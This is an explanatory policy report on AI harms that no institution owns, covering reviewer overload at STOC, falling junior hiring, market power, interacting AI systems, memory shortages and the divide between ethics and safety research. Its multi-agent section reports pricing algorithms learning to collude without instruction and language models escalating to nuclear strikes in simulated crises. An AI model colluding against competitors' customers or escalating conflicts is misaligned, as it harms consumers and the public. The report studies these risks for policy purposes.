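Research papers, court filings and job applications used to take time to write, which discouraged many weak submissions. Suppose a weak paper has a 5% chance of getting into a conference, and acceptance is worth $10,000 to its author. The expected gain is $500, which wouldn't justify a month of writing but would justify spending $50 to generate the paper with AI.

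The extra papers leave reviewers less time for each one, so they make more mistakes. Those mistakes make weak papers more likely to be accepted, which encourages people to submit more of them. Bergstrom and Gross have modelled this feedback, according to *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which notes that concern about the volume of submissions is older than AI.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, shows how quickly the reviewing load can grow. It received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its organisers said they expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. The STOC website lists 1,665. If each paper needed three reviews and the 99 committee members wrote them all, each would write about 50, compared with 24 for 800 papers. In practice, they can share the work with outside reviewers,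 but those reviewers are also busy.

The organisers' other worry was that AI lets people solve open problems without understanding them. Such authors could not answer questions at a conference whose purpose is partly to let researchers learn from one another. STOC therefore adopted several rules as an experiment:

- Nobody can be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names.
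- Authors must disclose any substantial use of AI, and reviewers may use it too.
- An author must explain the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.

The video requirement restores some of the effort that AI removed. AI may help prepare the slides, but a human author has to appear and present. Reviewers don't have to watch, so the rule adds little to their work. But according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. That could be hard on good researchers who are nervous on camera or not fluent in English.

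Reviewers have more work when submissions double, but they don't necessarily make worse decisions. STOC won't announce its choices until February 2027. Some of the additional papers are probably good, since AI now helps researchers produce better results as well as more of them. Feige (2026) adds in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that AI can make reviewing faster and better.

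The journal *Organization Science* provides better evidence on quality. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026), citing work by Gartenberg and colleagues, reports that submissions to the journal rose by 42% after the launch of ChatGPT. Most of the increase came from manuscripts with a lot of AI-generated text, and editors were much more likely to reject those without sending them to reviewers. This screening still worked, but it left editors with work that the effort of writing a paper used to spare them.

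The same paper describes a similar rise at arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before formal review. Monthly submissions nearly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Since October, arXiv has limited each person to two papers a month.

These rules can conflict. STOC required authors to submit every paper to arXiv before the conference's 2 November deadline. A researcher who finished five papers in October could submit two that month and two more on 1 November, but would need a co-author to submit the fifth.

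Limits on the number of submissions may also fail if applicants make each one denser, with more pages, references or patent claims, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues they will. If a limit halves the number of submissions but each becomes twice as long, reviewers have just as much to read. According to the paper, this is likely to happen fastest where people can do nearly all the work on a computer, and more slowly in fields that depend on clinical trials or fieldwork.

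#### Employers, courts and consultations

Employers face a related problem, because a polished application no longer shows much about the applicant. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from an online freelance marketplace to simulate hiring when written proposals carry no information about ability. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers got 19% fewer jobs, and the least able fifth got 14% more. The simulation covers one kind of market, and employers who can interview or test applicants should choose better.

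*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025), which models hiring for junior research jobs, suggests remedies similar to STOC's video, including short oral explanations and live coding. These should help, but an employer with 1,000 applicants can't watch all of them write code.

A judge can fine a lawyer who cites cases that AI has invented, but somebody has to look them up first. Public consultations are even more exposed, because officials usually have to accept comments from anyone. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission about internet regulation in 2017 were fake. Those comments were sent before modern chatbots existed, and they used false identities, which the authorities could investigate as fraud. If a million people now ask a chatbot to write a comment and send it under their own names, they break no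 law, and some may be taking part in a consultation for the first time.

#### Local owners

Institutional overload does worst on the naming part of the test. None of the repository's 24 subdomains is devoted to it, and the nearest, the devaluation of human effort, mainly covers creative work and the industries that depend on it. Most people who study overload are economists or researchers who study science itself. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that science, law and medicine face the same underlying problem but have mostly dealt with it separately.

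Responsibility for preventing harm is clearer here than it is for the shared factual record. STOC's committee has a duty to choose papers well and the power to change its rules, which it did within months. A court or government department can change its own procedures too, provided it has enough staff. But each institution protects only itself, and an author rejected by STOC can send the same paper to the next conference. SIGACT, the professional body that approved STOC's rules, could coordinate the theory conferences it sponsors, but it has no authority over employers, courts or the companies whose products made the submissions easy to produce.

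## Harms from job markets, concentrated power and interacting AI systems

Some harms that look neglected in AI policy documents may already be the responsibility of labour ministries, competition authorities, financial regulators or utility regulators, which existed long before AI. These bodies usually act after a specific event, such as a layoff, a merger or a request to connect a building to the grid, but AI can do damage without any such event.

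### Fewer first jobs

A company that adopts AI can shrink its staff without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer beginners as people leave. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, suggest that beginners might suffer first because AI handles written-down knowledge well, and that is most of what a new graduate offers. Experienced staff also know things that nobody has written down.

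The three Stanford economists used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. They compared occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. Other researchers have made similar comparisons in France and Canada.

| Country and period | Measure | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, November 2022 to June 2026 | Employment, ages 22–25 | Down 11% | Up 10% |
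| France, since November 2022 | New permanent contracts, ages 21–29 | Down 28.3% | Down 7.5% |
| Canada, November 2022 to December 2025 | Employment, ages 15–29 | No significant difference from other jobs | Up about 5% across all jobs |

The American study is best known for a gap of 19%, which comes from the first row of the table. Employment in the exposed jobs stands at 89% of its starting level, which is 19% lower than the 110% it would have reached if it had also grown by 10%. The figure doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

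The French figures come from a study by the central bank and the business school HEC, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). They count new contracts, so they can fall much faster than employment. The Banque de France's own account of the research, *Generative AI*, adds that contract terminations have fallen too, and that firms using AI intensively don't differ significantly from others in total employment.

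An example shows how these results fit together. A firm with 100 staff that loses 20 a year has to hire 20 to stay the same size. If only 14 leave, it hires 14, so hiring falls by 30% while the firm still employs 100 people. Existing staff are more secure, but people looking for their first job have fewer chances.

*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that employment grew more slowly among people under 30 than among those aged 30 to 49, but that exposure to AI made no significant difference. The younger group starts at 15 and includes many students and shop workers, so it could hide a problem among recent graduates. However, the number of coding professionals under 30 stagnated while the number aged 30 to 49 grew. A later Statistics Canada study also found little evidence that AI had reduced youth hiring, according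 to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

The Bank of Canada looked at unemployed people instead and found that those seeking work in highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding it, although people in such jobs lose or leave them at about the same rate as everyone else. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers grew from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025. Both Canadian results could be right if more people now compete for exposed jobs, since employment would then keep growing while each applicant's chances got worse.

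#### How much of this AI caused

Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, and managers may hesitate to train a beginner over video. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler tried to separate the effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring, using 243 million records of new hires from four English-speaking economies. The effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI largely disappeared, according to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*.

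Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap they found persists after controlling for remote work, so the two teams disagree. They also concede that the gap shrinks when they control for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. They make no causal claim. But the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates peaked, which makes high borrowing costs a less likely cause. It also appears mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rose in those where people use it to assist their work.

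Evidence from Scandinavia is mixed as well. In Norway, 35% of workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe (the EU average was 15%). Researchers there used three methods and found no evidence that AI made young workers particularly vulnerable, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026). In Sweden, young people are finding it harder to get jobs in AI-related fields, but Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) links the overall fall in job adverts mainly to a weak economy.

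Young people in the United States and France probably have fewer openings in jobs exposed to AI. How much of the decline AI caused is still uncertain, but even a small share could be a mid-severity harm. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the French loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. If AI caused all of it and each missing contract cost someone €2,000 in pay, the total would be €150 million a year, enough for the "severe" level. If AI caused a quarter of it, the total would reach that level in about three years.

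#### Creative work

Freelancers feel a fall in demand sooner than employees because clients can stop ordering. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) studied a large online marketplace after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers in the most affected occupations, such as writing and editing, got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. These effects are early and modest, and they come from one platform.

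Forecasts are gloomier. A 2024 study for CISAC, the international federation of authors' societies, predicted that AI would put 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. CISAC wants AI companies to pay its members, so it had reason to favour a high estimate.

Copyright law gives creators some protection when a company copies their work, but much less when a model competes with them. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about training on books, a US judge reasoned that large numbers of AI-generated books could harm authors enough to make the copying unlawful. He still ruled for Meta because the writers who sued had produced no good evidence of that harm. An illustrator whose clients switch to an image generator would have an even weaker case if the new images resembled nobody's work in particular.

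#### What labour ministries already own

Governments accept a duty to help people whose jobs disappear. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) holds that public authorities will need to support affected workers as they change occupations, even though it considers AI's net effect on employment uncertain. In Canada, a spokesperson for the jobs minister promised to "ensure no worker gets left behind" (Morrison, 2025). Labour ministries also have money for training and unemployment benefits.

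Their powers mostly depend on somebody losing a job. US federal law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and since 2025 New York has asked them whether automation was a reason. An employer that leaves 50 junior posts unfilled doesn't have to notify anyone. In many countries, a graduate who has never worked can't claim unemployment insurance.

Ministries could act on this with existing tools, such as subsidised apprenticeships. Taxonomies name the harm fairly often and labour economists study it intensively, so it would be misleading to read much into the finding that 2% of US federal AI documents mention the devaluation of human effort. Institutions have responsibility for dealing with unemployment, whatever causes it. They have partial responsibility for dealing with the disappearance of junior posts and, outside copyright, hardly any for dealing with the falling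 value of creative work.

### Power in markets and power in politics

Few companies can afford to train a leading AI model, and those that succeed can spend the income on training the next one. Some of them also sell the computing power that their rivals need, or own the phones, browsers and search engines through which people reach AI. A company that does all of this can favour its own products at several points in the supply chain.

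Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding the results. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 30% of the world cloud computing market in the second quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. The squares of these shares are 900, 400 and 169, which add up to 1,469, and the many smaller providers add little. Under US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so cloud computing is below the threshold even though three companies have 63% of the market.

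The measure also treats each market separately. Google designs AI chips, rents out computing power, builds models, runs the largest search engine and owns part of Anthropic, one of its competitors. In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google and five other large technology companies.

Customers have so far benefited from falling prices. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in about two years. Prices wouldn't fall that much if one company controlled the supply of models. But low prices are little evidence of who has political influence, and competition law does little to address that influence.

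| Source of power | Does competition law cover it? | Other possible owner |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive deals that shut out rivals | Yes. In 2025 a US judge barred Google from making them for its search engine and its Gemini app | None needed |
| Taking over a competitor | Yes, if the authority can show a likely loss of competition | None needed |
| A large investment without control | Only sometimes. In 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI did not qualify for a merger review | Unclear |
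| A lead won with a better product | No, unless the company then abuses it | Tax authorities can redistribute some of the gains |
| Spending on elections | No | Election regulators, where the law sets limits |
| A government that depends on one AI supplier | Rarely | Procurement offices |
| Executives who decide how a widely used model treats political subjects | No | Unclear |

Some AI investors and executives already put large sums into politics. They back Leading the Future, a US political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. US law sets no limit on such spending if the group doesn't coordinate with the candidates.

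Adding competitors wouldn't necessarily help. Five AI companies of equal size could compete hard for customers, satisfy every competition authority and still lobby together against the same bill. More competition could even worsen another harm, the race to release models early. Splitting a leading developer into three would spread its power but add two companies to that race. And if developers agreed to slow down, a competition authority might reasonably ask whether they had formed a cartel.

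Concentrated power appears in 41% of taxonomies, and researchers in several fields study it. Catastrophe researchers worry that a few people could gain lasting control, or that gradual disempowerment could leave everyone else without leverage. Fairness researchers ask who gets left out, and competition economists study prices and market access.

Competition authorities have a duty to address market power and strong legal powers to do so, but they are slow. The US government sued Google over search in 2020 and obtained a remedy in 2025, by which time chatbots had changed the market. Responsibility for overseeing political power is split among several bodies. An election regulator can check a donation and a procurement office can ask for a second supplier, but neither has to consider what happens when the same company funds campaigns, runs a ministry's software and answers voters' questions.

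### When AI systems interact

Two AI systems can each work as intended and still do damage together. Hammond and colleagues' 2025 report on multi-agent risks divides such failures into three types according to the systems' goals. Correlated error is a related problem that doesn't require the systems to interact.

- **Miscoordination.** The systems want the same result but act incompatibly. Two self-driving cars both try to let an ambulance through, one by pulling left and the other by pulling right, and they block the road.
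- **Conflict.** The systems want different results and leave everyone worse off. Two purchasing agents bid against each other for scarce medicine until neither hospital can afford enough.
- **Collusion.** The systems cooperate when people need them to compete, for example by keeping prices high.
- **Correlated error.** Many identical or similar systems make the same mistake, so that one system's failure no longer has another's success to offset it.

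The remedies can conflict. If all cars used the same driving model, they would pull over to the same side, which would solve the miscoordination. But a fault in that model would then affect every car.

#### Evidence of conflict and collusion

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the governments of rival countries in simulated crises. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended with models deploying nuclear weapons. No real government delegates such decisions to a chatbot, and newer models may behave differently, so the results justify caution but are a poor basis for forecasting.

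Evidence of collusion between pricing programs comes from real markets as well as simulations. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than competitive prices and to punish a rival's price cut with a temporary cut of their own. They never exchanged messages, and nobody had told them to collude.

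Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only if both adopted pricing software. The researchers inferred who had adopted the software from sudden changes in how stations set prices, so some classifications may be wrong. The pattern is still what we would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other.

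Competition law can deal with some of this. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, partly because competing landlords gave the company private data. But US law on price-fixing generally requires an agreement. If two programs learn separately to keep prices high, a prosecutor may have no agreement to prove, although tenants or drivers pay just as much.

#### Similar models and repeated rejection

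The hiring example from the fairness taxonomies compared five employers whose screening errors were independent with five who used the same model. Most real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose each employer still wrongly rejects 20% of 10,000 qualified applicants, but they buy five different models that all make more errors on unusual CVs. One applicant in ten has such a CV. Each model rejects these applicants 65% of the time and the others 15% of the time, so the average is still 20%.

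If the models' decisions are otherwise independent, the chance that all five reject a given applicant is:

0.1 × 0.65<sup>5</sup> + 0.9 × 0.15<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.012, or 1.2%

| Screening at the five employers | Chance of rejection by all five | Applicants affected |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.032% | 3 |
| Three share a model and two have independent errors | 0.8% | 80 |
| Five different models with a common weakness | 1.2% | 117 |
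| All five share a model | 20% | 2,000 |

In the third case, the chance of being rejected by every employer is about 36 times as high as it would be with independent errors, and all but one of the 117 people affected have unusual CVs. The correlation between any two employers' errors is only 0.14 (0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors), which an auditor could easily dismiss as negligible.

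Different vendors' models seem to share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, chance alone would produce about 33%. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies.

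Better models still make fewer mistakes in total, which could outweigh the correlation. Nobody knows how often this happens in real hiring, because few researchers can follow the same applicants across employers.

#### Who could act

Only five of the 74 taxonomies mention multi-agent risks, although researchers in a small field study them. The Cooperative AI Foundation, the charity that published Hammond's report, supports this research.

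Financial regulators are already responsible for part of the problem. After the 2010 flash crash, US regulators introduced automatic pauses for shares whose prices move too fast. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and finance ministries, warned in 2024 that widespread use of similar models could make firms trade in the same direction. These bodies have a duty to protect the whole market, so they can act without first finding a faulty program.

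Nobody has a comparable duty towards job applicants as a group. An equality regulator can investigate a model that disadvantages women, but having an unusual CV is not a protected trait. Each employer answers for its own decisions, and each can show an error rate of 20%. Failures that arise between AI systems are among the clearest cases in the evidence of a harm that nobody is responsible for, except in finance and a few other closely supervised industries, such as aviation, though nobody knows how much damage these failures do.

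### Electricity, water and cheap phones

The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of world consumption, and projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. AI accounts for much of the growth but only part of the total, since data centres also store photographs and process payments.

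The burden is very uneven. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024. In the eastern United States, the grid operator PJM pays power stations to be available when demand peaks, and customers cover the cost. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the bill for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centres. PJM serves about 67 million people, so this is roughly $139 per person, although businesses pay some of it. The sum is near the top of the "severe" level.

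Data centres' water use is a smaller national problem than many people think. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi et al., 2024) estimated that American data centres directly used about 66 billion litres in 2023. That is around 200 litres per resident for the year, less than one person uses at home in a day. The power stations that supplied them used about 12 times as much. A single large site can still strain a dry town's supply.

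Public bodies have the duty and the power to act on environmental harm from AI, although it appears in only 6% of US federal AI documents, compared with 38% of taxonomies. Utility regulators decide who pays for new power lines, environmental agencies license generators, and local authorities can refuse building permits. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin. These bodies may still decide badly or give in to pressure for investment.

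#### The price of memory

AI data centres also compete with phone makers for memory chips. By late 2025, demand exceeded what manufacturers could supply and prices surged, as the market research company IDC describes in *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025). Higher memory prices affect cheap phones most, because an extra $20 adds 20% to the cost of a $100 phone but 2% to that of a $1,000 phone.

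Early in 2026, IDC expected the average smartphone to cost 14% more that year and shipments to the Middle East and Africa to fall by 20.6%, the steepest drop of any region mentioned in Circuits Assembly's *Smartphone Shipments to Fall 13% in 2026 on Memory Shortage*. In *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026), IDC later nearly doubled its forecast price rise to 27.6%, which would bring the average to $581, and forecast a record 16.7% fall in shipments worldwide.

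Phones priced under $100 may not return. More than 170 million of them sold in 2025, and Popal (2026), an analyst at IDC, expects this part of the market to stay unprofitable even after the shortage eases in 2028. Popal also expects the smaller Android brands that rely on cheap phones to shrink the most, and some to leave the market.

If phones under $100 disappear, not all of the 170 million people a year who would have bought one will go without a phone. A model that cost $90 and now costs $120 leaves the category even if just as many people buy it. Other people will keep an old phone or buy a used one, which IDC's shipment figures exclude. Popal, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report that manufacturers are repackaging older models and using 4G versions to stay below $200, so some buyers will get a worse phone for the same money. But if 100 million buyers each paid $50 more, it would cost them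 $5 billion in total. And for many people in poor countries, a cheap phone is the only way to get online or make a payment.

None of the repository's 24 subdomains explicitly covers this harm. "Environmental harm" includes the materials and carbon footprint of AI hardware, but not the hardware's effect on the price of other goods. Shelby and colleagues include digital divides in their "macro socio-economic" subtype, which could cover a person who can't afford a phone. The closest entry may be one from Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 list, on people who miss the benefits of language models because they lack the hardware. In the harm described here, though, demand for AI is the reason someone can't buy a device.

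When AI companies outbid phone makers for memory, the buyers who face higher prices are mostly poorer than the people who gain. An economist could object that this is how markets normally work: memory manufacturers earn more, and high prices encourage them to build factories. Every large new industry raises the price of something, and a taxonomy that listed all such effects would be endless. That is a good reason not to ban anything, but the buyers still aren't compensated.

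Market analysts follow the memory shortage closely, but none of the three AI research communities treats it as a main subject. Competition authorities could act if memory manufacturers fixed prices, as several did around 2000, but a real shortage is not illegal. A government in Africa that wants its citizens online can cut the tax on a $90 phone, but it has no say over what a factory in South Korea makes.

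## Why some harms have no owner

National borders partly explain why nobody protects the buyers of cheap phones. Most other unowned harms need a different explanation, and four are worth testing: AI researchers work in separate communities, legal claims usually need an identifiable victim, slow harms are hard to measure and trace, and funding and attention go to clear cases.

A good explanation also has to account for financial instability and strain on power grids, which have owners even though they too build up slowly and have many causes.

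### Two research fields that seldom engage

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured how often papers on AI ethics and AI safety deal with each other's concerns. They collected 3,555 papers, up to July 2025. Of these, 1,775 make up the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES, and the other 1,780 are safety papers from peer-reviewed publications and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers.

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, which is how directly it addresses the other field's positions, and on integration, which is how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high, and the combinations of high and low scores give four modes. The researchers left out 19 papers because they could not find the full text.

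| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement: the paper keeps to its own field | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalized coexistence: it places both fields' concerns side by side | Low | High | 72 |
| Radical confrontation: it rejects the other field's view of the problem | High | Low | 32 |
| Critical bridging: it works through the disagreements and looks for joint solutions | High | High | 59 |

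The 59 bridging papers often apply a safety method, such as training a model on human feedback, to an ethical question, such as whose values the model should follow. None of them addresses how to make systems robust against attack, while a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to take up the tensions between the fields, but their scores don't measure motive. Someone who tests a fairness measure for search rankings has no particular reason to discuss rogue AI. They also don't compare these fields with other neighbouring fields, where disengagement may be normal. Most cardiology papers, for example, presumably ignore cancer research.

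The scoring is only moderately reliable. The two researchers checked all 172 papers that the model had first placed in the three rare modes, plus 100 random papers from the disengaged group. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with the model was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's explanations for the scores they disagreed with and changed their own scores where they were persuaded, so the higher figures don't come from an independent check.

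Still, the main result would hold even if the model made many errors. Even if it classified all 100 random papers correctly, it could plausibly have misclassified about 3% of the disengaged group, or another 100 papers. Disengagement would then account for more than 92% of the total.

#### Exclusive and shared concerns

Some concerns belong almost entirely to AI ethics, including software that manages workers, data collection without consent, unequal climate effects, and people's inability to challenge automated decisions. Others belong almost entirely to AI safety, such as systems that improve themselves, AI agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reach their answers.

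Ethics and safety researchers both worry about opaque models, poor benchmarks, undocumented training data, weak governance, deliberate misuse, wrongly specified systems, and systems that fail when conditions change. But they often want different things from the same work. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that helps a rejected borrower appeal, while a safety researcher may want to check a model for deception.

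One of the two researchers also labelled each paper with up to three risks, using only its title and abstract. Nobody checked these labels independently, but the differences between them are very large.

| Risk | Times assigned |
|---|---|
| Biased automated decisions | 843 |
| Erosion of civic discourse and social justice | 127 |
| Accumulative systemic risks | 114 |
| Erosion of a community's knowledge | 85 |
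| AI systems with conflicting goals | 66 |
| Emotional dependence on AI | 17 |
| Unequal wages, job displacement and mass unemployment | 15 |
| Loss of skills and excessive automation | 9 |

The collection rarely covers job losses or the loss of skills. Closer cooperation between the two fields would do little to address these harms, because neither field has much work on them to share.

Cooperation between safety and ethics researchers might help more with interacting AI systems. Safety researchers study how agents collude or fail to coordinate, and some ethics researchers have warned that agents built from the same components could fail together. A study of five employers that share a hiring model would need both kinds of knowledge. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers that both engage with the other field and address the collective safety of many AI systems.

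#### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on ethics or safety, selected from 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. In 83.1% of collaborations, both authors belonged to the same field.

That figure probably overstates the separation. The rates for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) produce 83.1% overall if the calculation excludes people whose work falls under both fields, who make up 51% of the authors in the network.

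Roytburg and Miller also stress that the fields depend on a few well-connected people. The top 1% of authors account for 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. But when the researchers shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of this dependence seems to come from the shape of the network. Better evidence shows a real but fairly modest divide, as 16.9% of safety and ethics authors can reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

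The amount of research on a harm is also a poor guide to whether anyone is responsible for preventing it. The energy used to train and run AI received 14 labels in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, yet public bodies have both the duty and the power to manage data centres' electricity use. AI that pursues its own goals is a central subject of safety research, but few US federal documents mention it. The separation between research communities helps explain why we know little about some harms, but it is a weak explanation for why nobody has to prevent them.

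### Claims that need a victim

Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, gives a more convincing explanation. Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and separates three kinds. Suppose the police use a facial recognition system that often misidentifies people of colour:

- **Individual harm** falls on a person whom the police wrongly stop.
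- **Collective harm** is the sum of the harms to everyone in that position.
- **Societal harm** falls on an interest that everyone shares, here the interest in living in a society that treats people equally. It affects even people whom the system never scans.

The distinction divides systemic harms into collective and societal ones. If a chatbot's wrong advice about refunds costs 20 million people $100 each, the harm is collective, because the $2 billion is the sum of their losses. Losing the sources that both sides of an argument accept is a societal harm, because the resulting politics affect even people who never use a chatbot.

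The victims of collective harm often have little reason or ability to act. Smuha describes three obstacles. In the "knowledge gap problem", people don't know that a system harmed them, as when a job applicant can't tell that five employers used the same model. In the "threshold problem", the loss is too small to justify a lawsuit. In the "egocentrism problem", someone accepts a practice because they benefit from it, such as giving personal data to a free app, even though the data may later help a campaign manipulate other voters.

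A further obstacle to suing over societal harm is that the person who wants to sue may have suffered no separate injury. Citizens have an interest in fair courts even if they never appear in one. But if judges start approving an AI system's recommendations without understanding them, a citizen with no case in court usually can't challenge the practice.

Some of this focus on individuals may be inherited from research ethics. A Kennedy School paper quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *What does safe responsible AI really mean* traces risk frameworks like the one in the EU AI Act to rules for medical and behavioural research on human subjects. Those rules deal mostly with study participants, who are easy to identify.

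Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) reaches a similar conclusion about European law. Its *Collective Societal Risks* (2026) argues that AI's gradual effects on whole populations largely fall between established legal categories. The systems are often lawful. For example, a shopping site may rank products in a way that slightly changes what each customer buys, and over several years this could shut smaller sellers out of a market. According to the Board, EU rules centre on individual harm, identifiable incidents and clear causes, and this example may have none of them.

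Law can protect an interest that people share, as EU environmental law does. Smuha points out that it lets members of the public challenge certain official decisions without proving that they suffered harm. AI law has moved slightly in the same direction. Smuha criticised the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act because it gave citizens no right to complain to a national authority. The final Act gives them that right, but only for breaches of the Act, so it is little use against a practice that the Act allows.

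The need for a victim therefore explains why many harms have no owner, including why no one is responsible for applicants as a group. It doesn't explain why legislators made an exception for rivers but not for hiring.

### Slow harms with many causes

One possible reason some harms have no owner is that they are harder to measure than pollution. Smuha compares societal harm to environmental damage because both can appear long after the cause and build up from acts that would be harmless alone. An inspector can test a river for mercury, but there is no comparable test for the health of public debate.

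Suppose half of all adults know how to register to vote, and AI errors reduce that share by half a percentage point a year. Two surveys of 1,000 people each can distinguish a change from chance only if it is about 4.4 points or more, so the decline would take almost nine years to show. With 20,000 people in each survey, it would take about two years.

Measurement is partly a matter of money, and a government could afford the larger survey, but someone still has to decide to pay for it. When a harm has no owner, no one has a duty to collect evidence about it, and the lack of evidence makes it hard to argue that the harm needs an owner.

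Finding the cause is harder, because the same decline might come from worse schools, fewer local newspapers or a change in the voting rules. Smuha also describes a "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is spread across a system's components, the people in an organisation that uses it, and the network of organisations that use similar systems.

The hiring example shows why such responsibility is hard to divide even when we know what happened. Five employers share a model and all reject the same 2,000 qualified applicants. If one of them switched to independent screening with the same 20% error rate, only 400 of those applicants would still be rejected by all five. Each employer's choice therefore made the difference for 1,600 people. Across the five employers that adds up to 8,000, four times the number of people harmed.

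The employers could reasonably object to paying for 8,000 victims when there were only 2,000. Each could also argue that the harm would not have happened without the other four. A court would need a rule for sharing the blame, but a regulator could require some variety in screening without deciding whose fault the rejections were.

Financial regulators already work this way when they pause trading in a crash. The difficulty of attributing harm is therefore a serious obstacle to compensation but a smaller one to prevention. It also doesn't explain the phone buyers' position, because analysts can measure the price of memory quite accurately, yet nobody is obliged to lower it.

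### Careers, money and the distraction dispute

Researchers have practical reasons to prefer studying harms they can measure quickly. A doctoral student can test a model for racial bias on public data within months. Testing whether junior programmers who rely on AI can still find faults ten years later would take longer than the doctorate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's labels fit this account, with 370 for fairness measures and nine for work on who loses jobs or gains productivity.

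Another, simpler explanation for these numbers is that most people who publish at computer science conferences are better trained to build a fairness measure than to study a labour market. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not examine funding, although they suspect that money and politics may be the main causes of open hostility between the fields. Nobody has yet tested whether careers and grants keep researchers away from slow harms.

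Existential risk is also an awkward exception, because many people work on it even though there are no past cases to count. If researchers and funders do favour some harms, they seem to favour measurable or dramatic ones, and a gradual loss of skill among accountants is neither.

#### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many AI ethics researchers think existential risk has taken attention from harms that are already happening. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, collect several of their arguments. Mark Riedl, for example, warns that research funding and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson calls existential risk a fantasy and accuses its promoters of trying to interfere with regulation. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, similarly dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks".

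Häggström (2024) replies in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that the total amount of attention may not be fixed. Suppose ethics research receives 60% of a $100 million budget for studying AI's effects. If alarm about extinction raises the budget to $150 million, ethics research could fall to 45% and still receive $67.5 million, more than before. If the budget stays the same, ethics research would lose $15 million at that smaller share.

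Häggström, who discloses that he works mainly on safety, expected to find both sides telling each other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's results agree, since 26 of the 32 papers they classed as confrontational came from ethics. Those 26 are under 2% of the field's papers, so most ethics researchers aren't publishing attacks.

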